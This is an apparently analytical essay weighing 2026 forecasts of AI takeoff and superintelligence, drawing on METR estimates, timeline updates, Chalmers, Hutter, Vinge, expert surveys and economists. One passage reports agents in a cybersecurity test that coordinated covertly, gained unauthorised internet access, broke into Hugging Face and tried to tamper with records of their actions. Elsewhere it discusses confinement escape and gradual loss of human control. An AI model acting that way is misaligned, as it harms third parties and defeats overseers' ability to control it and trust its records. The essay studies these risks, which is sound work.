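Many of the forecasts from November 2026 are much faster, and METR's report on Anthropic prompted several of them. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Over the next year and a half, the group's own forecasts were often later than that, but they have now moved back towards it.

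Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best team of human researchers if it could have only one of the two. All the forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027. The second, a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters put the chance that it arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

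These figures imply a very short takeoff. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything can do AI research, so both milestones would have to occur within about 14 months of the forecast.

The update relies mainly on METR's estimates for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take them to mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They get this figure by dividing the doubled pace by the 1.2 expected without AI. Even the fastest version of their model, from August, had put the chance of a figure that high by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also guessed too low, expecting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

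The group then extended several trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending recent progress in research taste, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over points to late 2027, and the trend in employees' reports of their own productivity points to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moves the date later because it rules out some of the steepest paths.

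The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds less than it seems to. If METR's estimate for one company is too high, most of the dates move together. The forecasts have also shifted quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a lab's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

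Christiano's view is now close to theirs. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that Christiano gave three lectures with the same message.

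This one-in-three case would probably count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's own 2018 test. If a superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within a year, output would not have doubled over a four-year period first. The takeoff could still count as slow if the economy took many years to respond.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a lab's human researchers | Probably in 2027 |
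| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one third within a year |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can replace a lab's human researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Erdil | Software-driven intelligence explosion | 10% to 20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median date of 2040 |

In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the sceptical case to Kokotajlo. Erdil described a software-driven explosion as roughly ten years of progress in six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is consistent with a small chance of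 a very fast takeoff because he expects the change to take much longer otherwise.

The two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely. That may be true for a government deciding whether to prepare, but the difference is large for the question of what experts believe, because only one of them expects an explosion soon.

Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that forecasts measured in months are outliers even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years. This community is small and its members follow the same evidence, so several alarmed forecasts in one month are not independent findings.

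A small experiment shows why a burst of progress can be hard to extend. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* recounts that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. An AI agent then cut it to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days, but needed another five days to reach 1 hour 39 minutes. We can't tell from one small model what a lab would achieve with many projects to choose from, but the daily gains shrank considerably within a week. The article adds that labs must divide their chips between research and paying customers, which also limits the speed of progress.

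### What the capability index shows

Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. That is about 17% faster, a much smaller difference than the 1.9-fold increase that METR found at Anthropic.

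The figure for Anthropic depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

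The case for acceleration also relies on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. With so few recent data points, it is hard to tell a single jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Another year of scores would show which it was, because progress should return to its old rate after a single jump.

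A deeper problem is the scale itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Suppose three yearly models score 100, 110 and 130. Progress seems to have doubled in speed, because the gain rose from 10 points to 20. A different test might rank the models in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, which would make the pace look steady. Both tests show which model is better, but the claim that progress became twice as fast also requires every point to represent the same amount of ability.

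Tying the points to computing power is one way to give them a fixed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use a conversion in which tripling software efficiency adds about seven points, so 14 points a year corresponds to a ninefold gain in efficiency. A lab moving twice as fast would gain the equivalent of 81-fold a year. If the conversion holds for Anthropic's models, it makes the doubling there more meaningful, but it still doesn't show how much better a model has become at research.

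High scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

### What task lengths show

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person. The people METR times are new to each project, so experienced staff would often need less time.

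On the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, the task length has doubled about every 197 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. At the slower rate it grows 3.6-fold a year, and at the faster rate almost sevenfold. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw a similar drop in the doubling time, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

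This is some evidence of acceleration, but the choice of tasks affects the result. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks therefore made progress look about 26% faster, which is a large difference when the whole increase is around 50%.

If task length keeps doubling every 131 days, it would grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a full month of work in about 15 months. So the change could be fast even if the percentage growth rate stays the same.

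METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a particular date. That counts against explosive growth in those years, when AI did little of the research, but it doesn't cover the later period now in dispute. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, so the test became least precise when evidence of acceleration would have been most useful.

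Task length could also accelerate without a matching acceleration in ability. A person who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a twelve-month one, so the last doublings may need less new skill than the early ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what finite task length, if any, would mean that AI can replace a lab's programmers. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the task length he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If task length doubles every 131 days, that one judgement brings the forecast forward by about seven months.

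Naam objects that real research is much harder than the test. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that task length doubles with every five points on its index. From this, Naam calculates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours. In OpenAI's records for July, the task length at the same success rate was about 15 minutes for real research, a sixteenth as long.

A sixteenfold gap, though large, would by itself only delay the forecasts by about a year and a half, the time the best models take to gain four doublings, or 20 points on the index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the more serious charge that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real task length at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

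The results differ at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. So the length of task they could handle at a fixed, fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is roughly compatible with METR's trend. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. The Russian article adds OpenAI's warning that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the comparison isn't exact.

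METR has since tried to measure what its older tasks leave out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results on much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so a fast takeoff led by AI would require models to get much better at this too.

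## The claim that AI will far surpass people and change history

The last component claim is that AI would far surpass people and cause a break in history. A fast takeoff would not be enough to make this true, since AI might improve very quickly for a year and then level off as a slightly better scientist than the best person alive. Either half of the claim could also be true without the other. AI could far surpass people while laws, factories and habits kept daily life much the same for decades. Cheap copies of an AI that was only a competent engineer could transform the world, even if AI never surpassed people.

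### From slightly better to far better

Chalmers argues for the step from AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument works like a row of dominoes:

1. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin.
2. Any system that beats its creator by that margin can create a successor that beats it by at least the same margin.
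3. So, unless something interferes, each system creates a more intelligent one.
4. Enough of these steps lead to AI++.

The second line depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in step with intelligence. Suppose each round of improvement raises intelligence by 10%, and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence. The thesis then has to hold for only 49 rounds. The rounds don't have to get shorter, so AI could reach that level without an explosion.

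Diminishing returns could stop the process early. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, which never adds up to more than about 21%. The last machine would be more intelligent than any person but nowhere near AI++. We can't use the estimates of *r* to predict which of these patterns to expect, because they measure how cheaply a lab can run AI researchers, not how intelligent those researchers are.

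The argument also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. Calling a machine "100 times as intelligent" as a person therefore means little unless the machine can do things that people can't.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a decision to stop. People might refuse to build such systems, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests.

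### Faster minds and smarter minds

A machine could outperform people just by thinking faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say what else.

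The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examined this difference by imagining a society of simulated people whose computers keep getting more powerful. The effect depends on how they use the extra power:

- If it speeds up the people and their simulated surroundings equally, they notice nothing, except that the outside world seems to slow down.
- If it speeds up only the people, they have more time to think between events. Their decisions should improve, but they get less new information for each hour of thought, so there may be a limit to how much this helps.
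- If it adds more people, each one is only as intelligent as before. The society may invent things faster, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Most models of a software-driven intelligence explosion describe something like the last case, because they count how many AI researchers a lab can run. A million copies of a good researcher could make discoveries very quickly, even if none of them had an idea that a good researcher couldn't have.

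Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion with a fixed amount of computing power "seems implausible", even with better algorithms, though he gave little argument for this. There must be some limit to what a given set of chips can do, but AI developers have been getting more ability out of the same computing power every year, and nobody knows how much further they can go.

In practice, speed and intelligence are hard to separate. A chess program finds better moves if it has more time, so a faster computer makes it a stronger player. The distinction matters more to whether people could follow what the machines were doing. Hutter points out that people could record minds that were only faster and replay them in slow motion. Slowing down the recording wouldn't help people understand a mind whose ideas were beyond them at any speed.

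### Where the ceiling might be

Physics limits how powerful computers can become, because signals can't travel faster than light and a finite amount of matter and energy can do only so much computing. Hutter thinks today's computers are so far from this limit that reaching it would be close enough to a singularity. He cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 calculations a second. The brain uses only about 20 watts, but the largest data centres can draw tens of millions of times as much power. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence.

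The task can also limit how far AI could surpass people. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take far more computing than anyone can do, so in practice there is always room to improve.

Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg had earlier proposed a general measure of intelligence that has a maximum as well:

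*intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V*

Here V is the agent's expected performance in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The total lies between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but better agents could keep getting closer to it.

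Hutter shows that whether intelligence appears to explode depends on the scale used to measure it. It can't grow without limit on this scale, which ends at 1. But if we use 1/(1 − intelligence) instead, scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. He finds the original scale more natural for chess, where a tiny gain in score is a tiny gain in skill. But in a contest between two agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage could decide the outcome.

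This claim depends on how far people fall short of the best possible performance. Hutter doubts that people are already nearly as good as possible at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people are near the limit in some important tasks. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections depend partly on chance and on facts that nobody has, so more intelligence can improve forecasts only so much.

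This is plausible for elections, but a system that forecast them no better than people could still be far better at designing drugs or finding flaws in software.

Engineering could impose a lower limit than physics does. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge described a scenario without a Singularity, in which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness. He would bet on stagnation if programmers continued to design software in the traditional way, but he thought the Singularity was probably coming if the most powerful systems started to seem more like animals than machines. Today's AI models fit his description of the Singularity path better, because developers train them instead of writing out their rules.

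### How many researchers expect superintelligence

AI Impacts also asked researchers for the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013.

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median within 2 years | Median within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI greatly surpasses every person in most professions | 10% | 75% |
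| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | AI is vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Respondents in the surveys typically thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow within two years but gave it at least an even chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom asked about "most" professions, which is easier to achieve than all of them, and many of their respondents came from conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI. Their higher figure of 75% therefore doesn't show that researchers later became more doubtful. The 29 respondents who were among the most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 50%, the same as AI Impacts found in 2016.

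The surveys also start counting from different points. Müller and Bostrom's survey starts when AI can do most jobs as well as a typical person, so AI has much more improving to do. In the AI Impacts surveys, AI is already better than people at every task when the thirty years begin, and respondents judge only whether its lead becomes vast. None of the surveys defines how large a lead that is.

The 60% also assumes that human-level AI arrives. In 2023, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Multiplying these answers to two separate questions gives a rough 30% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2047 and superintelligence follows within thirty years. The overall chance of superintelligence by 2077 would be somewhat higher, because human-level AI could also arrive after 2047 and improve quickly.

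Respondents gave higher chances, 20% and 80%, to a dramatic speed-up in technological progress over the same periods. Many researchers therefore seem to think that large numbers of roughly human-level machines could transform technology even if none were vastly more intelligent than people.

### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

AI has now solved problems in mathematics that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It helped settle one that had been open for 87 years, and about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

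These successes don't show whether the agents were smarter than mathematicians or just did more work. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about 100 years of nonstop work, so this could be what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

Success in mathematics is only weak evidence that AI will become vastly better at all professions, because few of them have anything like a proof that a computer can check. Chan and colleagues say AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does in general, which would give society more time to respond.

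### Whether the future becomes unpredictable

"A break in history" can mean that people can no longer predict what comes next, that they lose control of it, or that the economy and daily life change beyond recognition. Any of these could happen without the others.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. He compared the change to the difference between animals and people. Animals usually adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can ask "what if?" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this much faster still would outpace human forecasts.

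The economist Robin Hanson objected to the comparison, arguing that a goldfish can't understand people because it can't handle abstract ideas at all. People can, so he thought they should be able to understand a more intelligent mind at least in general terms. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this. He still leaned towards his original claim, but he defended only a milder one, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He also described a superhuman mind that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but its intuition would be extraordinarily good.

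In *Singularity*, a post to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object to the milder wording. He and Vinge had ended up with fairly similar views, though Vinge had conceded more.

Hutter gives one reason to take the stronger claim seriously. A society of machines would have good reason to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so people watching from outside might be unable to tell that anything intelligent was happening. But this is an extreme case, and it assumes that the machines don't try to explain themselves.

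People can also predict a result without predicting how it will come about. A beginner who plays a leading chess program can't predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing. Similarly, mathematicians can know from a computer-checked proof that a theorem is true before any of them understands why. If AI far surpasses people, we should expect many more cases in which people know what a system has achieved but not how. That would be a large change, but it wouldn't make the future impossible to predict.

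In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of researchers, 64% of respondents gave some probability both to extremely good long-run outcomes from human-level AI and to extremely bad ones, such as human extinction, but 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

### Whether people lose control

Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge thought it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. To argue that confinement wouldn't work, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the captors. Over several such years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine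 safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

The thought experiment shows that speed could be dangerous even without deeper intelligence. But it assumes that the prisoner wants to escape and that the captors have no fast helpers. If people could use trustworthy AI systems to supervise the others, the difference in speed would matter much less. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

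They also describe how people could gradually lose control. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A system with goals its developers didn't intend could then build the same goals into its successors.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI doesn't have to be far above the human level to get out of control for a while. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. People discovered this and the loss of control was temporary, but a break in history would require one that people couldn't reverse.

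In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked one group about the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 51% put it at 10% or more. They asked another group about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The second share should be at least as high as the first, because the second question includes every case covered by the first. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that respondents weren't calculating these probabilities very carefully. Most of them expected people not to lose control in this way.

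### Whether adoption limits the impact

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change the world slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is usually the slowest step. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around the new power source. The people who run hospitals, courts and power grids have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can kill people or ruin lives.

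Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, so their term "normal technology" doesn't mean a minor one. They reject the idea that a jump in AI's abilities would produce an equally sudden jump in its effects.

Chan and colleagues accept much of this. They write that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology significantly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But they also identify effects that can happen before the rest of society adapts. AI companies can use a better model in their own research almost immediately. A government could use a lead in AI to gain a decisive military advantage, for example in cyberspace, while most of its citizens' jobs stayed the same.

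Harm can also spread faster than protection. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Slow adoption then makes the break in history worse, because it delays the defence more than the attack. In cybersecurity, however, Chan and colleagues think that defences could keep up because, like the attacks, they are mostly digital.

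Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts of sudden growth across the economy. It does less to rule out a sudden change in who holds power, because that might require only one company or government to adopt the technology.

### A technology of the century, the millennium or the epoch

The LEAP panel has estimated how large AI's impact will be by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average probabilities from April and May 2026:

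| Level that AI reaches by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts therefore see about a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, and about a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture. The outcome they consider most likely fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI quite well. Only the highest level clearly matches Vinge's description of a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth".

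Whether agriculture counts as a break in history depends on what we measure. Hanson estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Farming therefore made growth almost 280 times as fast, and industry made it another 60 times as fast. Measured by growth rate, agriculture was an enormous break, but it took thousands of years to spread. A similar increase today would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

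The panel's answers have risen since it first answered the question in the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice rose from "technology of the decade", the level that credit cards reached, to "technology of the century". The changes were moderate, with three quarters of participants staying within one level of their earlier forecast.

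Many experts on the panel apparently expect AI to change history before it can do every kind of intellectual work, as AGI would. The panel's forecasts imply about a 20% chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists by 2039, compared with the 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from medians and the other from averages.

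### What economists forecast

Economists expect much less disruption. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the United States between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, as well as from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026), the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

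If that happened, the median economist expected the American economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% if AI progressed as the economists themselves expected. The faster growth would make the economy about 25% larger by then. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55%, and AI would cause about half of that decline, or 10 million lost jobs. The richest 10% of people would hold 80% of the country's wealth, the highest share since 1939.

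These would be serious changes, but not a break in history. At 3.5% a year, an economy takes 20 years to double, and the United States grew about that fast in the 1990s. The economists were quite uncertain, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Even at 7%, doubling would take ten years, much longer than the four years in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

The economists gave reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power stations and data centres take years to build. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% a year or more. That record is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than it seems, because none of those economies had machines that could do most of their work.

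The rapid scenario also falls well short of superintelligence. An AI that manages a company as well as a very good chief executive isn't as far above people as people are above mice. The 3.5% therefore doesn't show what economists think would happen if AI reached that level.

Disagreement about how capable AI will become accounts for only 5.2% of the variance in the economic forecasts, according to the study, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Karger and colleagues say experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Better evidence about how fast AI is improving would therefore settle only a small part of the argument. Economists could learn more by watching output and employment in the first industries where AI does most of the work.

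American GDP might not capture a real break in history. Some of the forecasters who expected the fastest growth doubted that it would still be a useful measure in a radically changed world, and a few thought the United States might no longer exist.

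## Which claims carry the most weight

Much of the public argument about AI is over how capable it will become, yet disagreement about that accounted for only about a twentieth of the variance in the economic forecasts. A claim can attract plenty of attention without making much difference to a conclusion. "Weight" can mean at least three things:

- credence, or how probable people think the claim is
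- consequence, or how much the conclusion changes if the claim is false
- attention, or how much advocates and critics argue about it

An important claim can go undiscussed because everyone is confident that it's true. For example, friends planning a picnic discuss the weather, not whether the park will still be there, even though their plan depends on the park.

The table ranks the six claims by their importance to the full argument, which goes from today's AI to an intelligence explosion and then to a break in history.

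| Component claim | Credence | Consequence: what remains if it is false | Attention from advocates | Attention from critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can match people at all intellectual work | 2nd | 6th: an explosion, with narrower effects | Low | Low |
| AI can take over AI research | 1st, by inference (surveys ask only for dates) | 1st: people still set the pace | High | Medium |
| Each improvement speeds up the next | 4th | 3rd: a burst of progress that doesn't build on itself | High | High |
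| Computing power, data and time will not stop the process | No survey | 2nd: perhaps not even a burst | Medium | High |
| The change will be fast | 5th | 5th: a break in history, but a gradual one | High | Medium |
| AI will far surpass people and change history | 3rd | 4th: an explosion that levels off early | Medium | Medium |

The credence ranks are rough because the surveys asked different people about different events. The estimates range from an 80% chance of AGI this century to a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of human-level AI. No large survey has asked how likely AI is to take over AI research. But AI that can do all intellectual work can do AI research, so this claim should get at least as much credence as the claim that AI will be able to do all intellectual work. The interviews by Field and colleagues fit this ranking. Participants generally predicted that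 AI would gradually become an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

The other ranks are judgements. The order also depends on which conclusion the reader cares about. Someone who mainly wants to know what will happen to jobs should put first the claim that AI will match people at all intellectual work.

Bottlenecks rank above acceleration because they could stop more of the process. Even if improvements don't keep speeding each other up, a lab could get a burst of progress when AI takes over the research. But if research can't go much faster without more chips, the lab may not get that burst either. No survey has asked experts about bottlenecks, so we don't know how likely they think the second most consequential claim is.

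### Multiplying uncertain steps

A common objection is that an argument with many uncertain steps has an improbable conclusion, even if each step looks plausible. If the conclusion requires all six claims, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

The arithmetic is right, but small errors in the estimates compound. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, explains that someone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and slightly underestimating the probability of each. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 95%, the probability of all six is 74%. A cautious person who estimates 85% for each step gets 38%.

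People can also forget to estimate the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. Suppose AI has taken over AI research and made it ten times as fast. A shortage of chips evidently hasn't stopped the process by then, so the chance that a shortage won't stop it later should be higher than it looks today.

Some steps also have alternatives. If the software loop fades, better chips might keep progress accelerating, and AI could surpass people without any acceleration. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route gives the chance of that route only. But slightly overestimating each of several routes inflates the combined chance. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance that at least one works, but at 15% each the total rises to 56%.

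Combining many people's answers creates another problem. Suppose experts estimate the chance that each of three claims is true, assuming the earlier claims are true. Half of the experts give each claim a 90% chance, and the other half give each 30%.

| | Each claim | All three claims |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts | 90% | 73% |
| The other half | 30% | 3% |
| Average | 60% | 38% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%, but the experts' average for the whole argument is 38%. Neither figure is close to any one expert's opinion. The 22% is too low because multiplying the averages doesn't account for the fact that the experts who accept one claim also accept the others.

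The error can go the other way. If half the experts give one claim 90% and another 30%, and the other half do the reverse, each expert's estimates multiply to a 27% chance that both claims are true. Multiplying the average estimates, which are 60% for each claim, would give 36%.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which AI experts' beliefs were strongly correlated and formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey was about risk, but if beliefs about an intelligence explosion cluster in the same way, multiplying the averages for the separate claims will make the whole argument look less popular than it is.

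Medians are even less suitable for multiplying. Suppose one person gives two claims chances of 90% and 10%, a second gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives them 80% each. The median for each claim is 80%, and multiplying the medians gives a 64% chance that both are true. Multiplying each person's two chances instead gives 9%, 9% and 64%, and the median of those is 9%.

We can't check how the medians from different surveys fit together, because different people gave the answers. Multiplying the 80% chance of AGI by the "about even" chance that the argument for a feedback loop is correct, and then by the 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up, gives a figure of 8% that means very little. The surveys define human-level AI differently, and the 20% already includes respondents' doubts about the feedback loop, so the calculation counts those doubts twice. Multiplying is safer when the same people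 answer both questions and the second question assumes that the first event has happened.

### What critics attack

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, gave six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. Yampolskiy replied to all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), although he had published almost the same list of objections two years earlier. So they disagreed mostly about how much the objections count. Walsh thought a singularity was unlikely, while Yampolskiy leaned towards expecting one.

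| Walsh's argument | Component claim in question | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A dog that thinks faster still won't play chess | Each improvement speeds up the next | Nobody has tested this, and a dog with thousands of years of training might learn |
| Human intelligence isn't a special tipping point | The change will be fast | It may be, because in theory people and universal computers can compute the same things |
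| Being good at a task doesn't make a system good at improving itself | AI can take over AI research | A system that beats people at everything also beats them at AI research |
| Returns diminish | Each improvement speeds up the next | Shrinking gains can still add up without limit |
| Intelligence has limits | AI will far surpass people | The limits may be too far away to matter |
| No computer can solve some problems | AI will far surpass people | A superintelligence doesn't have to solve them |

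Of the six arguments, Walsh considered the one about self-improvement among the strongest, and Yampolskiy called it probably the strongest. It has also held up the worst over time. Walsh's evidence was that better speech recognition had not led to better deep learning, and that people had worked hard for every improvement in the algorithms, but AI now finds some of those improvements itself. AI still needs people, so part of the objection stands. Naam notes that in Anthropic's figures, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

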